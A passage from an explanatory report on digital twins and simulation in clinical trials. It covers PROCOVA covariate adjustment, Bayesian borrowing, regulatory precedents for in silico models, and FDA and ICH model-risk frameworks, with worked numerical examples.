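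The correlation must also hold in new patients. It can drop if standard care has changed or if a measurement the model relies on is often missing. PROCOVA allows for this by multiplying the estimated correlation by a factor, λ. Unlearn's rule of thumb is a λ close to 1 after extensive validation on outside data, and perhaps 0.5 if the developer built and validated the model on the same records. In the example, a λ of 0.9 raises the number of controls from 120 to 133, and a λ of 0.5 raises it to 177, which undoes most of the reduction.

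Shrinking only the placebo group makes the groups unequal in size. Schuler and colleagues showed that if the groups are unequal and the drug helps some patients more than others, adding a score can make the estimate less precise, though they thought such cases might be rare. Adding an A × m term to the regression fixes this by letting the score have a different slope in each group.

Finally, the formula compares adjusting for the score with not adjusting at all, although most analysts would at least adjust for initial severity. The score improves on ordinary measurements only if it captures something that a linear adjustment for those measurements misses. In the Alzheimer's training data, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with the outcome, which explains 19% of the variance. One subscore from the cognitive test that patients took on entry had a correlation of 0.39 by itself,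 which explains 15%.

### What regulators have accepted

EMA's *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022) accepted the method for the primary analysis of phase 2 and 3 trials with continuous outcomes, such as scores on a scale. EMA reasoned that PROCOVA is a special case of ANCOVA and therefore has its properties. The application did not cover survival times, yes-or-no outcomes, or regressions with the A × m term.

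EMA did not qualify any procedure for building the model. It could not foresee whether prediction would succeed in every disease, so each sponsor has to show that its own model works on independent data. EMA warned that complex machine-learning models are prone to overfitting. It also noted that ordinary ANCOVA can outperform a more sophisticated model whose score is fixed in advance, because ANCOVA fits the weight of each measurement to the trial's own patients, while the fixed model's weights may suit a different population.

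A sponsor may use the score to justify enrolling fewer patients, but only if the sample size calculation allows for uncertainty and the trial stays large enough for its other purposes, such as assessing safety. A trial with 80 fewer placebo patients gives a less precise estimate of how often side effects occur without the drug. EMA also noted that when the groups differ in size, a score that works better in one group than in the other can raise the false-positive rate. It accepted Unlearn's proposed remedy of using robust standard errors, but objected that Unlearn's demonstration on a past trial had left out patients who dropped out, which would be unacceptable in a real submission.

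FDA reached a similar view. It turned down Unlearn's application to a pilot programme for novel methods because its existing guidance, *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products* (2023), already covered PROCOVA. Fisher (2024), in *US FDA comments on Unlearn’s PROCOVA methodology*, reproduced the agency's comments on the company's blog and took them as confirmation that the method is acceptable. They do confirm that, but FDA also wrote that PROCOVA "may or may not lead to a more precise treatment effect estimate" than traditional ANCOVA, and that it is usually good practice to calculate the sample size as if there were no adjustment. A sponsor who follows this advice still enrols all 400 patients but gains power. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance of detecting the effect rises from 80% to about 90%.

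Few sponsors seem to have taken up the method so far. European regulators see only a few submissions that combine several measurements into one prognostic score, and not many that use machine learning, according to notes of their May 2026 meeting with industry statisticians, published by the statisticians' federation EFSPI (2026). Some work extends beyond continuous outcomes. Owkin announced an EMA letter of support, which is weaker than a qualification, for using deep-learning scores to adjust survival analyses in mesothelioma and liver cancer.

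### Promised and achieved reductions

Schuler and colleagues tried PROCOVA on a finished trial of DHA, an omega-3 fatty acid, in 402 people with Alzheimer's. They calculated that a sponsor planning the trial with the score could have enrolled 321 people, 20% fewer. They then reanalysed the results. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on cognition was ±2.02 points without adjustment, ±1.72 after adjusting for 37 ordinary starting measurements, and ±1.69 after adding the score. Adjusting for the ordinary measurements reduced the variance by 27%, and adding the score increased the reduction to 30%. Trials rarely adjust for that many measurements, so the score might have added more in practice. DHA had no significant effect in any of the analyses.

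More recent reanalyses come from drug companies working with Unlearn. Wang, Florian and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of AI‐generated digital twin (DT) methodology*, used AWARE, a phase 2 trial in which AbbVie tested the antibody tilavonemab in 453 people with early Alzheimer's. The scores correlated with two 96-week outcomes at 0.36 and 0.31. Unexplained variance fell by about 11%, and the team estimated that the trial could have used 5–10% fewer participants. Yakubu, Bogert and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating randomized clinical trials in Alzheimer’s Disease*, studied three phase 3 trials with Johnson & Johnson. They compared the score with the standard adjustment, a harder test, and found that the score could cut variance by 5–10% and the placebo group by 7–17%.

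Unlearn has quoted higher figures for the same trials. In NeurologyLive's *Utility of Digital Twin AI-Generated Models to Improve Patient Selection*, Unlearn's chief commercial officer cited reductions in AWARE of up to 15% in the overall sample size and 26% in the control group. An Unlearn post gives 13% and 23%, and the product page *The scientific intelligence layer for clinical development* gives 17% and 25%.

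| Reanalysed trials | Larger figure | Smaller figure |
|---|---|---|
| DHA | 20% fewer participants (Schuler and colleagues' planning estimate) | 3% less variance than with ordinary measurements |
| AWARE | 13–17% fewer participants (Unlearn) | 5–10% fewer participants (Wang and colleagues) |
| Three phase 3 Alzheimer's trials | up to 33% fewer controls (Unlearn) | 7–17% fewer controls than with standard adjustment (Yakubu and colleagues) |

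Part of the discrepancy comes from how the saving is counted. In a trial with two equal groups, a correlation of 0.36 lets the sponsor cut both groups by 13% or the control group alone by 23%, so the two figures reflect the same gain. The 33% for the phase 3 trials is what a correlation of about 0.44 would give compared with no adjustment. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the 33% comes from that easier comparison.

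Outside Alzheimer's, Unlearn reports an 18% fall in variance in a completed trial of the antibiotic ceftriaxone for ALS, a fatal nerve disease. With that reduction, the trial would have needed 92 fewer participants than the 513 it had.

The neural network may not be the main reason for such gains. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care*, Omidi, Bacsu and colleagues (2026) report reductions of roughly 9–15% in sponsors' reanalyses, and say that an independent team achieved about the same with a simpler nearest-neighbour method. *A digital twin methodology using real patient data for sample size reduction* describes a method of this type, in which each participant's "twins" are similar real people from an older database.

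In each of these reanalyses, the trial had already enrolled all its patients when investigators calculated how many it could have spared. *Leveraging digital twins for sample size reduction* (Kusiak, Mak‐McCully and colleagues, 2025) is a further step from practice because it uses a synthetic dataset built to resemble a trial of the Alzheimer's drug donanemab. Committing to a smaller trial in advance is a harder test. Unlearn says that one large drug company has done so, with a 20% reduction in an early ALS trial. Boehringer Ingelheim and Microsoft are at an earlier stage and will first study whether the idea is feasible in lung disease, according to Move the Needle's *Boehringer Ingelheim and Microsoft explore digital patient twins for drug trials* (2026).

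### Borrowing outside controls

PROCOVA uses past patients only to make predictions, whereas Bayesian borrowing uses their outcomes directly. The analyst first uses data from outside patients to form a prior, a statement of what the control group's average probably is, and then updates it with data from the trial's own controls.

Take a trial with 200 treated patients, 120 randomised controls and no predictions, where scores have a standard deviation of 10. An earlier trial had 80 placebo patients. If the analyst gives them full weight, the estimated control average is

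(120 × average of trial controls + 80 × average of earlier controls) / 200.

When the two sets of controls come from the same population, this is as precise as having 200 randomised controls. It reduces the number of patients needed by 80, as does a prediction with a correlation of 0.5.

The difference matters when the earlier patients are not comparable to the current ones. If they fared 2 points worse, perhaps because care has since improved, the estimated control average is 80/200 × 2 = 0.8 points too low, and a drug with no effect would seem to help by 0.8 points. With a standard error of 1 point, this raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 13%. If the earlier patients instead fared 2 points better, a real benefit would look 0.8 points smaller, and the chance of detecting it would drop from 80% to 52%.

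Dynamic borrowing gives outside patients more weight the more closely their results match those of the trial's controls. The crudest version is an all-or-nothing rule, under which the analyst pools the two sets of controls unless they differ significantly, which in this example means by more than 2.8 points. The table gives the chance that a useless drug passes the test.

| How much worse the outside controls truly fare | No borrowing | Full borrowing | Borrowing only if the controls agree |
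|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| 2 points | 5% | 13% | 11% |
| 4 points | 5% | 36% | 11% |
| 6 points | 5% | 67% | 6% |

The rule works well against large conflicts, which show up in a comparison with the trial's controls, but it does little about a 2-point gap, because 120 controls and 80 outside patients can easily differ by that much by chance.

Bayesian versions reduce the weight gradually. One common choice, the robust mixture prior, combines a prior based on the outside patients with a vague one that carries about as much information as a single patient. If the analyst gives each a 50% weight at the start, the outside prior's weight rises to 87% when the two control averages match exactly and falls to 14% when they differ by 4 points. The method still works least well at moderate gaps, such as 2 points, where the outside prior's weight is 73%.

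Dynamic borrowing also has drawbacks. If the outside patients fare 2 points better than the trial's controls, the all-or-nothing rule leaves a 62% chance of detecting the drug's benefit, compared with 68% if the sponsor ignores the outside data. The sponsor doesn't know in advance how much the analysis will borrow, so it has to simulate many possible gaps before it can choose a sample size. It also needs enough randomised controls to reveal a conflict with the outside data, which limits how far it can shrink the group.

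Stricter rules for borrowing outside information reduce false positives but also shrink the trial less. Schuler and colleagues cite Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2020), who concluded that outside information typically cannot increase power if the false-positive rate must never exceed its limit. A sponsor who borrows accepts some extra risk that a useless drug will be approved in return for a smaller trial, and has to judge how far the outside information could plausibly differ from the trial's own controls. Participants at the May 2026 meeting considered early scientific advice from regulators particularly important for complex Bayesian designs.

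Unlearn also offers a Bayesian version of PROCOVA, with a prior learned from how well the model predicted outcomes in past trials. The company says Bayesian methods could increase the 20% reduction in the early ALS trial to 28%. In its application to EMA, Unlearn wrote that standard PROCOVA controls the false-positive rate for any prognostic model, but that the Bayesian version limits it "under reasonable conditions".

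## Where has simulation already replaced human or animal data?

Sponsors who use PROCOVA or borrow outside controls still randomise some patients to a control group. In a few other cases, regulators have let a simulation replace a whole study. The cases below concern an artificial pancreas, drug interactions, a generic gel, the dosing schedule of a cancer drug and the heating of pacemaker leads in scanners. None of these simulations replaced the trial that first showed a treatment worked.

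### Virtual patients instead of animals

People with type 1 diabetes produce too little insulin to control their blood glucose. An artificial pancreas connects a glucose sensor under the skin to an insulin pump, and an algorithm sets the dose. If the algorithm gives too much insulin, it can cause dangerously low blood glucose (hypoglycaemia). Developers therefore need some evidence that a new algorithm is safe before they try it on people, and they used to get that evidence from animals.

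In January 2008, FDA accepted a simulator from the University of Virginia and the University of Padova as a substitute for these animal trials. In April, it cleared a human trial of a new algorithm on the basis of simulation alone. Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues (2009), in *In Silico Preclinical Trials*, explain how their simulator works. At its core are equations for how glucose and insulin move around the body. The one for glucose in the blood is

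dGₚ/dt = EGP + Rₐ − U − E − k₁Gₚ + k₂Gₜ.

Glucose enters the blood from the liver (EGP) and from meals (Rₐ). The brain and red blood cells use it at a constant rate (U), and the kidneys remove some when blood glucose is high (E). The last two terms represent the exchange of glucose with other tissues, where insulin controls how much the cells take up.

The full model has 26 adjustable quantities, such as how strongly insulin acts on the liver, and each virtual patient is one set of values for them. The simulator had 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. In a test, the virtual patient eats a meal and the equations give the true glucose level. A second model adds the delay and errors of a real sensor. The algorithm uses this imperfect reading to set the insulin dose. A third model then calculates how fast the insulin reaches the blood, and the cycle repeats.

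The team checked the virtual patients against human data on how far a unit of insulin lowers glucose in different people, and against glucose traces from children in a clinical study and from adults in whom researchers had induced moderate hypoglycaemia. They also compared the simulated sensor errors with those of 56 real sensors. About 67% of the simulated errors were within 10 mg/dl, compared with 69% of the real ones.

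Simulation also allowed tests that nobody could ethically run on people. In one, the pump jammed and emptied its 300-unit reservoir at full speed. A virtual patient who was very sensitive to insulin fell from 110 to 70 mg/dl in 37.5 minutes, while a resistant one took more than two hours to fall that far.

Kovatchev and colleagues argued that a large simulation accounts for differences between people better than a small animal study does. They also called simulation "a prerequisite to, but not a substitute for, clinical trials". Developers could discard algorithms that failed in the simulator, but those that passed still needed to be tested in people.

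The simulator's developers later described its weaknesses in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014). In 2008, they had reliable data on how the quantities vary together only for adults without diabetes, so they kept that pattern of variation and changed some of the averages. The first version also modelled hypoglycaemia poorly, although that is the main danger of too much insulin. A 2013 revision improved this part of the model, added the hormone glucagon, which raises glucose, and removed virtual patients with implausible physiology.

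The FDA accepted both versions only for simulating a single meal. Dalla Man and colleagues wrote that simulations of several meals would not be realistic, because the model left out changes in the body over the day. Yet the 2009 paper illustrated the simulator by comparing two algorithms over three days of three meals each. A later version added changes in insulin sensitivity during the day. By 2014, 32 academic research groups had used the 2008 simulator. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, a 2026 review, describes the 2008 simulator as the groundwork for two decades of similar simulators.

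### Interactions between drugs

Enzymes in the liver break down many drugs. If one drug blocks the enzyme that breaks down another, the second drug builds up in the body. Developers test for this by giving volunteers both drugs, but they cannot run a study for every combination.

A simple formula shows how one study can stand in for others. Let f be the fraction of a drug that one enzyme clears, and r the share of the enzyme's activity that remains when a patient takes a blocker. Total exposure to the drug then rises by a factor of

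1/(fr + 1 − f).

Suppose a strong blocker leaves 3% of the activity, and volunteers who take it have 7.9 times the usual exposure. Solving for f gives 0.9. Earlier studies with other drugs show that a moderate blocker leaves 25% of the activity. The predicted increase in exposure with the moderate blocker is 1/(0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1), or about threefold, and the developer may not need to test that combination in people.

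A physiologically based pharmacokinetic (PBPK) model does this kind of calculation in more detail. It represents the body as organs connected by blood flow and tracks the amount of each drug in each organ over time. *Physiologically‐based pharmacokinetic modeling to support bioequivalence and approval of generic products* (Tsakalozou, Babiskin and Zhao, 2021), by three FDA scientists, reports that developers and regulators have used such models widely for drug interactions, and also to choose doses for children, pregnant women and people with organ damage.

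Simulations replaced some human drug interaction studies for ibrutinib, a blood cancer drug that FDA approved in 2013. In a study of volunteers, ketoconazole, which strongly blocks the enzyme that breaks down ibrutinib, raised exposure to ibrutinib about 24-fold. For moderate blockers, such as the antibiotic erythromycin, the original prescribing information relied on physiologically based pharmacokinetic (PBPK) simulations to recommend a lower dose. The sponsor still had to run the ketoconazole study and another with a drug that speeds up the enzyme. Those two studies covered the extremes, and the simulated combinations fell between them. A PBPK model can only predict interactions through pathways that its developers have included.

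### A generic gel for arthritis

A company that wants to sell a generic drug has to show that it is bioequivalent to the brand-name product, meaning that the active ingredient reaches its site of action at the same rate and to the same extent. For most pills, measuring blood levels is enough. Diclofenac gel is harder to assess because it acts in the joint, which the drug can reach directly through the skin as well as through the blood.

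For generic versions of Voltaren gel, FDA recommends a study of blood levels in healthy volunteers and a clinical study of patients with knee arthritis. One applicant ran the first study and replaced the second with a physiologically based pharmacokinetic (PBPK) simulation. FDA approved its gel in May 2019, the first generic approval in which such a model supported bioequivalence.

The clinical study would have been a weak test. Suppose the brand-name gel improves pain by 5 points more than placebo on a 100-point scale, and a generic delivers 20% less drug. Even if the benefit falls in proportion, the two gels would differ by only 1 point. With a standard deviation of 20 points, a trial would need about 6,300 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Tsakalozou and colleagues say that clinical studies tend to be the least sensitive way to detect differences between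 formulations.

The model treats skin as a stack of layers. Diclofenac diffuses through them at a rate that depends on the difference in concentration between layers and on properties of the drug. The applicant measured the acidity, viscosity and droplet size of both gels and entered them into the model. The software had no compartment for the fluid in a joint, so the applicant resized the muscle layer to match the volume of that fluid.

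FDA's reviewers found that the model predicted blood levels tolerably well, with errors within the twofold margin they used. Predicted peak levels were 18% too low for the brand-name gel and 30% too low for the generic, and total exposure was about 75% too high for both. Predictions for the tissues under the skin did not match published measurements, which were few and highly variable. The reviewers considered the model only partially validated.

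The reviewers then adjusted the model themselves. The applicant had assumed that none of the diclofenac in deep tissue binds to protein, and the reviewers changed this to 99.7%. They also raised several values for how readily the drug passes between tissues by a factor of at least 100,000. Predictions for most tissues became reasonable, but those for joint fluid still disagreed with the only study that had measured the drug there.

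FDA could accept such a model because the question was about the ratio between two gels. If the model predicts twice the true amount of diclofenac in the joint for both gels, the ratio stays the same, much as a prediction error cancels in a randomised trial. The reviewers likewise argued that changing two uncertain quantities for the outer skin would affect both gels equally. In 78 virtual volunteers, total exposure in joint fluid was 97% as high with the generic as with the brand-name gel, with a 90% interval from 88% to 108%. Regulators usually require this interval to lie between 80% and 125%. As with generated patients, simulating more people would have narrowed the interval without making the model more accurate.

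Cancellation also fails if the model misjudges how a difference between the gels, such as droplet size, affects absorption. The applicant therefore tested the same software on 11 active ingredients in products such as patches, creams and gels. Most predictions agreed well with published measurements. FDA also had evidence that the two gels had no important differences in ingredients, had similar structures, released diclofenac at the same rate in the laboratory and produced equivalent blood levels in real volunteers.

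### Pembrolizumab every six weeks

Pembrolizumab, which the drug company Merck sells as Keytruda, helps the immune system attack tumours. The standard dose was 200 mg every three weeks, and Merck wanted to offer 400 mg every six weeks so that patients would need half as many visits. The new schedule might leave too little drug in the body before each infusion or too much after it.

We can roughly estimate the size of the change from pembrolizumab's half-life, which is about three weeks. When a patient gets 400 mg every six weeks, a quarter of the drug in the body is left by the next dose. Once levels have settled, the lowest amount T therefore satisfies T = (T + 400)/4, which gives about 133 mg. The table gives the same estimate for other schedules in a 70 kg patient.

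| Schedule | Lowest amount in the body | Highest amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mg/kg every 3 weeks | 140 mg | 280 mg |
| 200 mg every 3 weeks | 200 mg | 400 mg |
| 400 mg every 6 weeks | 133 mg | 533 mg |
| 10 mg/kg every 2 weeks | 1,192 mg | 1,892 mg |

Patients had already received the other three schedules. The new one has a much lower peak than the highest of them and almost the same trough as 2 mg/kg, the dose regulators first approved. *Evaluation of dosing strategy for pembrolizumab for oncology indications* describes similar response rates, survival and side effects across doses from 2 to 10 mg/kg in melanoma and lung cancer, so a somewhat lower trough probably makes little difference.

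Merck's own simulation used a more detailed model, based on 2,993 patients from five trials. In March 2019, the European Commission approved the new schedule for pembrolizumab given alone, based on this evidence. In July, Merck (2019) announced that FDA had accepted six applications for review. FDA then refused them, as Merck (2020) disclosed the following February. Merck resubmitted on 23 April 2020 and extended the request to every approved adult use. FDA approved the request five days later.

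Merck did not explain in its April announcements what FDA had objected to. Since the original applications, the COVID-19 pandemic had made each hospital visit riskier, and Merck had obtained early results from 101 patients with advanced melanoma who were taking the six-weekly dose. Cohen, Rapoport and colleagues (2024) report in *Pembrolizumab 400 mg every 6 weeks as first-line therapy for advanced melanoma* that these results supported the approval. The timing is consistent with either or both changes having led FDA to approve the dose.

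The trial tested the model's predictions directly, and measured drug levels fell within the simulated range after the first dose and, in the 73 patients with later measurements, once levels had settled. At that point, the lowest level between doses was about 22% below that of 200 mg every three weeks and 4% above that of 2 mg/kg. The clinical results are weaker evidence. Tumours shrank substantially or disappeared in 50.5% of patients (95% confidence interval 40% to 61%), but there was no control group, and a moderate loss of efficacy could go unnoticed in a trial of this size.

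FDA granted accelerated approval, which is conditional, and Merck said that keeping it might depend on confirmatory trials. The approval covered all adult uses, including combinations with other drugs, although Merck had built its model on data from patients with two types of cancer and the new trial had enrolled patients with one of them.

Regulators had already approved a longer interval for a similar drug, nivolumab, on modelling alone. *Extended-Interval Dosing Strategy of Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Lung Cancer* gives the predictions, which came from data on 3,817 patients. Compared with the original dose every two weeks, a larger dose every four weeks would give about the same average drug level, a 16% lower trough and a 45% higher peak. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, to their knowledge, pembrolizumab was still the only drug of this type with clinical data supporting such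 a simulation.

### Pacemaker leads in MRI scanners

A pacemaker lead is a wire that runs from the device to the heart. The radio waves in an MRI scanner can drive a current along it, which may heat the tip enough to damage heart tissue. Manufacturers need to know how hot the tip could get in any patient a hospital might scan.

Engineers estimate the heating at the tip as proportional to

|∫ S(l) E(l) dl|²,

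where E(l) is the electric field along the lead at a distance l from the tip, and S(l) describes how strongly the field at that point contributes to the heating. They measure S on a laboratory bench. To find E, they solve the equations of electromagnetism inside detailed digital models of human bodies. They then check the predicted heating by placing real leads in a tank of gel that conducts electricity as tissue does, and measuring the temperature at the tip.

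The square makes the result very sensitive to the lead's path. If the two halves of a lead contribute equally and in the same direction, the tip heats four times as much as it would from one half alone. If they act in opposite directions, they cancel and the tip barely heats. The worst case therefore depends on body size, the patient's position in the scanner and the route the surgeon chose. A computer can calculate the heating for thousands of combinations, including the worst ones, which could not be tested on people without deliberately risking burns to their hearts.

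A trial in patients was still necessary alongside simulation. FDA approved Medtronic's Revo MRI, the first pacemaker system designed for MRI, in 2011, after a trial in which 464 people received the device and a little over 200 of them had a scan. None had a complication from the scan, but in a group that small the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. The simulations and bench tests addressed the rare injuries that the trial could not rule out, and the trial tested for unexpected problems in ordinary use.

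### Learned models in 2025 and 2026

None of these cases depended mainly on machine learning. The skin model used statistical formulas to estimate some properties of diclofenac from its chemistry, and Merck fitted its dosing model to patient data, but both models took their basic structure from known physiology.

FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026), which covers the year to March 2026, lists no comparable precedent for a learned model among the main achievements. The only AI tool on that list is AIM-NASH, which in December 2025 became the first AI tool that FDA qualified for use in drug development. It helps pathologists score biopsies in trials for a fatty liver disease. The scores can determine whether a drug appears to work, but every biopsy comes from a real patient in a trial.

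FDA's list covers alternatives to animal testing, so it could easily omit any precedent for replacing control patients with a learned model. FDA's *New Approach Methodologies (NAMs)* page links to a database of examples from public review documents, where such a precedent might eventually appear. The page also describes a September 2026 rule that recognises computer models as a form of nonclinical test without changing how much evidence FDA requires.

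### What the accepted cases have in common

Each simulation was used to answer a narrow question. FDA asked only whether the diabetes simulator could screen algorithms before a human trial, not whether it was a good model of diabetes. The gel model had to compare two nearly identical products, and it did so acceptably even though its predictions for joint fluid were poor.

Researchers also knew how insulin lowers glucose, how enzymes clear drugs and how radio waves heat metal, and they had measured the main quantities in earlier experiments. The largest errors came from parts of the models where these measurements were scarce, such as hypoglycaemia in the first diabetes simulator and the deep tissues in the skin model.

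Most of the predictions were interpolations. The moderate enzyme blockers lay between no blocker and a strong one, and the new pembrolizumab schedule lay roughly within the range of doses patients had already taken. But every case also went somewhat beyond the data. The pattern of variation among the virtual diabetes patients came from people without diabetes, the gel simulation used healthy volunteers to represent people with arthritis, and FDA extended the pembrolizumab schedule to cancers outside the model's data. In each case, other evidence or a later trial limited the harm an error could do.

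In most cases, human data on the same product were available too. Volunteers had taken ibrutinib with a strong blocker, and others had used the generic gel. The diabetes simulator is the exception because nobody had tried the new algorithm, but people had used insulin for decades and the next step was a supervised trial. Regulators have not agreed on how specific the human data must be. The European Commission approved six-weekly pembrolizumab without results from patients on that schedule, while FDA approved it only after receiving some.

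These precedents are also less impressive than they first seem, because in each case simulation replaced studies that were weak, impractical or unethical. FDA's 2026 report says that over 90% of drugs that appear safe in animals never gain approval. A clinical comparison of two gels would have needed thousands of patients to find a meaningful difference, and nobody could have tested the worst cases of lead heating on people. A simulation can be better than such studies and still be much worse than a randomised trial of efficacy.

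These examples are also all successes, and companies have little reason to publicise failed attempts. The pembrolizumab refusal is well known partly because Merck announced it. If many rejected simulations also addressed narrow questions and involved known mechanisms, those features would not be enough for regulators to accept a simulation.

### Does this support simulating the efficacy of a new drug?

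To simulate a trial of the nerve disease drug, a developer would have to predict a chain of events. The dose determines the amount of drug in the nerves, which determines how much of its target the drug blocks. Blocking the target slows the loss of nerve cells by some amount, which changes the function score a year later. The precedents offer good support for predicting the first step and often the second.

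Most of the uncertainty lies in the rest of the chain. Suppose the model correctly predicts that the drug blocks 80% of its target, an enzyme, and that untreated patients lose 11 points in a year. If the enzyme causes half of the decline, treated patients lose 11 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 6.6 points, so the drug saves 4.4. If it causes a tenth of the decline, the drug saves 0.9 points, and if the enzyme is only a by-product of the disease, the drug saves nothing. All three versions of the model can fit the records of untreated patients and the measured drug levels equally well.

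Trials of pembrolizumab had already measured how patients fared at several doses, so Merck had to predict only the level of drug under a new schedule. The gel's developer likewise did not have to show that diclofenac relieves pain. Both simulations also compared two ways of giving the same drug, so many errors cancelled, whereas an error in the nerve drug's simulated benefit would not.

In 2006, researchers gave six healthy volunteers TGN1412, an antibody that monkeys had tolerated at doses up to 500 times higher. All six suffered a violent immune reaction and organ failure, because the antibody's target works differently in humans than in monkeys. In its report, FDA uses the case to argue for methods based on human biology. Laboratory tests with human blood cells can now predict such reactions, but scientists developed them after the trial. A simulation built in 2005 from the monkey data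 would probably have predicted that the antibody was safe.

Simulating efficacy is more defensible when trials have already measured how patients respond to different levels of the same drug. This can be true of a new schedule, formulation or dosing algorithm. Simulation is harder to defend for a second drug with the same target, because that drug may have other effects or reach different tissues. For the first drug against a new target, nobody has measured the effect on patients at any dose, so the first data would have to come from a trial.

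## What do regulators ask sponsors to show?

Neither FDA nor EMA has a single set of requirements for synthetic control arms, so a sponsor has to combine guidance on AI, modelling and external controls, much of it still in draft. The guidance documents on models share a method, in which the sponsor first states the question and the model's context of use. The sponsor then judges the model risk, which depends on how much the model influences the answer and how much harm a wrong decision would do. The higher the risk, the more thoroughly the sponsor has to test the model.

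FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) illustrates the method with two hypothetical cases. In the first, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and an AI model is the only basis for deciding which trial participants can go home after their dose instead of spending 24 hours in hospital. The model's influence is therefore high, and a mistake could kill someone, so the model risk is high. In the second, an AI system uses images of vials to check that each contains the right volume of a drug. A wrong volume would also be serious, but staff measure a sample of vials from every batch, so the system's influence is low and the model risk is medium.

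FDA tells sponsors to judge the harm of a wrong decision without considering how they use the model. Sponsors can therefore lower the risk only by relying less on the model, which usually means collecting other evidence.

### A synthetic control arm in seven steps

FDA's draft guidance on AI sets out seven steps. It gives no example of a control group, but sponsors can apply the steps to the nerve disease trial in which 100 patients take the drug and digital twins are the only comparison.

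In step 1, the sponsor defines the question: "Among adults diagnosed in the past two years, does the drug slow the loss of physical function over 12 months, compared with no drug?" The question is about the drug and does not mention the model.

In step 2, the sponsor defines the context of use. The model uses each participant's measurements at entry to the trial to predict their 12-month score without the drug. The average prediction is the only estimate of how the 100 patients would have fared untreated. The sponsor must also state whether other evidence, such as an earlier trial or animal studies, will help answer the question.

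In step 3, the sponsor assesses the model risk. The table gives plausible ratings for three uses of the same model.

| Use of the model | Influence | Harm of a wrong decision | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only comparison for 100 treated patients, to support approval | High | High | High |
| Covariate in a randomised trial with 79 placebo patients, to support approval | Low | High | Medium |
| Only comparison in an early trial, to decide whether to start a randomised one | High | Low | Medium |

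A wrong decision is equally harmful in the first two rows because FDA could approve a useless drug for a serious disease. Adding randomised controls lowers only the model's influence. The third row concerns a different question, and a later trial would probably catch the mistake.

In step 4, the sponsor plans how to test the model. FDA may ask for very little information about a low-risk model, but for a high-risk one it may ask for a long list of details, including the model's structure, why the sponsor chose it, where the training data came from, how the sponsor guarded against overfitting and how it checked the code. The sponsor also has to test the finished model on data not used to develop it, such as data from a different clinical trial.

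Suppose the sponsor tests the twin model on 150 placebo patients from such a trial. On average, the model predicts a decline 0.3 points too steep, which looks excellent. But if the errors for individual patients have a standard deviation of 8 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average error is

0.3 ± 1.96 × 8/√150,

or about −1.0 to 1.6 points. The true benefit of the drug in this example is 1 point, so the model's error could be larger than the effect it is helping to measure. Narrowing the interval to ±0.5 points would take about 980 untreated patients, and a rare disease may not have that many.

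FDA asks for confidence intervals for all performance estimates, which would reveal this problem, but it doesn't set a numerical threshold for passing. Its examples of performance measures, such as sensitivity, specificity and the area under the ROC curve, mostly describe how well a model sorts people into categories. For a control group, the model's average error matters more. If a model overestimates every patient's decline by two points, it still ranks the patients just as well, so its ROC area and its correlation with the outcomes stay the same. To find the error, the sponsor has to compare the average predicted score with the average observed score. FDA asks sponsors to compare predictions with observed data but doesn't specify averages.

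The sponsor must also explain why the test data are relevant to the new trial, because standard care may have improved since the data were collected. FDA calls this kind of change "data drift".

In steps 5 and 6, the sponsor carries out the plan and reports the results, including any departures from the plan. If the model does badly on the 150 patients and the developer adjusts it until it does well, those patients no longer provide an independent test, because they have helped to develop the model. FDA asks sponsors to explain and justify any such overlap between development and test data.

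In step 7, the sponsor and FDA decide whether the model is adequate for its context of use. If it isn't, the sponsor can add other evidence, test the model more rigorously, train it on more data, introduce safeguards, change the modelling approach, or revise or abandon the proposed use. For the nerve drug, a more rigorous test might need hundreds of untreated patients whom the sponsor cannot find. Randomising some of the trial's own patients to placebo may be easier, and it would move the model from the first row of the table towards the second.

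FDA strongly encourages sponsors to discuss the risk rating and the test plan with the agency before starting the tests. Early discussion is especially important for a control arm, because a sponsor that learns after the trial that its digital twins are inadequate can no longer randomise patients.

### The engineering standard behind the method

The method comes from engineering. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers developed a verification and validation standard, V&V 40, for physics-based models of medical devices. FDA based the first three steps of its AI draft on the standard's general concepts. The agency's 2023 device guidance takes a similar risk-based approach.

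Engineers who simulate the heating of pacemaker leads, for example, can verify the calculation by dividing the digital body into smaller cells and checking that the predicted heating barely changes. They validate the model by comparing its predictions with measurements in a tank of gel. They then have to judge applicability, which is whether agreement in the tank is good evidence about a lead in a patient.

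An engineer can also test parts of the model separately, such as the electric field and the lead's response to it. A neural network trained on patient records has no separate equations for the disease, so the sponsor relies much more on comparing its predictions with new patients' outcomes. The device guidance excludes standalone machine learning, so it seems to cover only part of a platform like adsilico's, which combines AI with physics.

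### The international guideline for drug models

ICH's M15 guideline, which FDA issued in final form in June 2026, applies the same method to all kinds of models throughout drug development. Sponsors fill in a standard table with the question, the context of use and ratings of low, medium or high, and must justify each rating.

M15 leaves more room for judgement than the examples in FDA's AI draft. When a model has little influence on a decision but a wrong decision would do great harm, whichever of these two factors is more important may determine the model risk. A sponsor could therefore argue that twins used as a covariate are low-risk, and a regulator could disagree because the decision concerns approval.

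M15 also rates "model impact", which is how far the proposal departs from what regulators normally expect. Using twins as the only control would have a high impact, because regulators normally expect a randomised comparison for a drug like this. A new kind of model that helps to choose between two safe doses might also have a high impact, but a low risk. The rating helps regulators discuss unusual proposals early.

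Regulators recommend that sponsors write an analysis plan before they see the data or run the analysis, and justify any later changes. Sponsors should also test how much the results depend on the model's assumptions and make the data and code available for review. M15 encourages validation on independent data and describes it as essential in some cases, presumably including high-risk control arms.

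### Rules for the comparison itself

A sponsor could complete all seven steps and still make an unfair comparison. The twin model might predict scores accurately for registry patients, while the trial measures function differently or enrols people with a better prognosis. FDA's *Considerations for the Design and Conduct of Externally Controlled Trials* (2023) deals with these problems. It concentrates on study design and contains no risk ratings.

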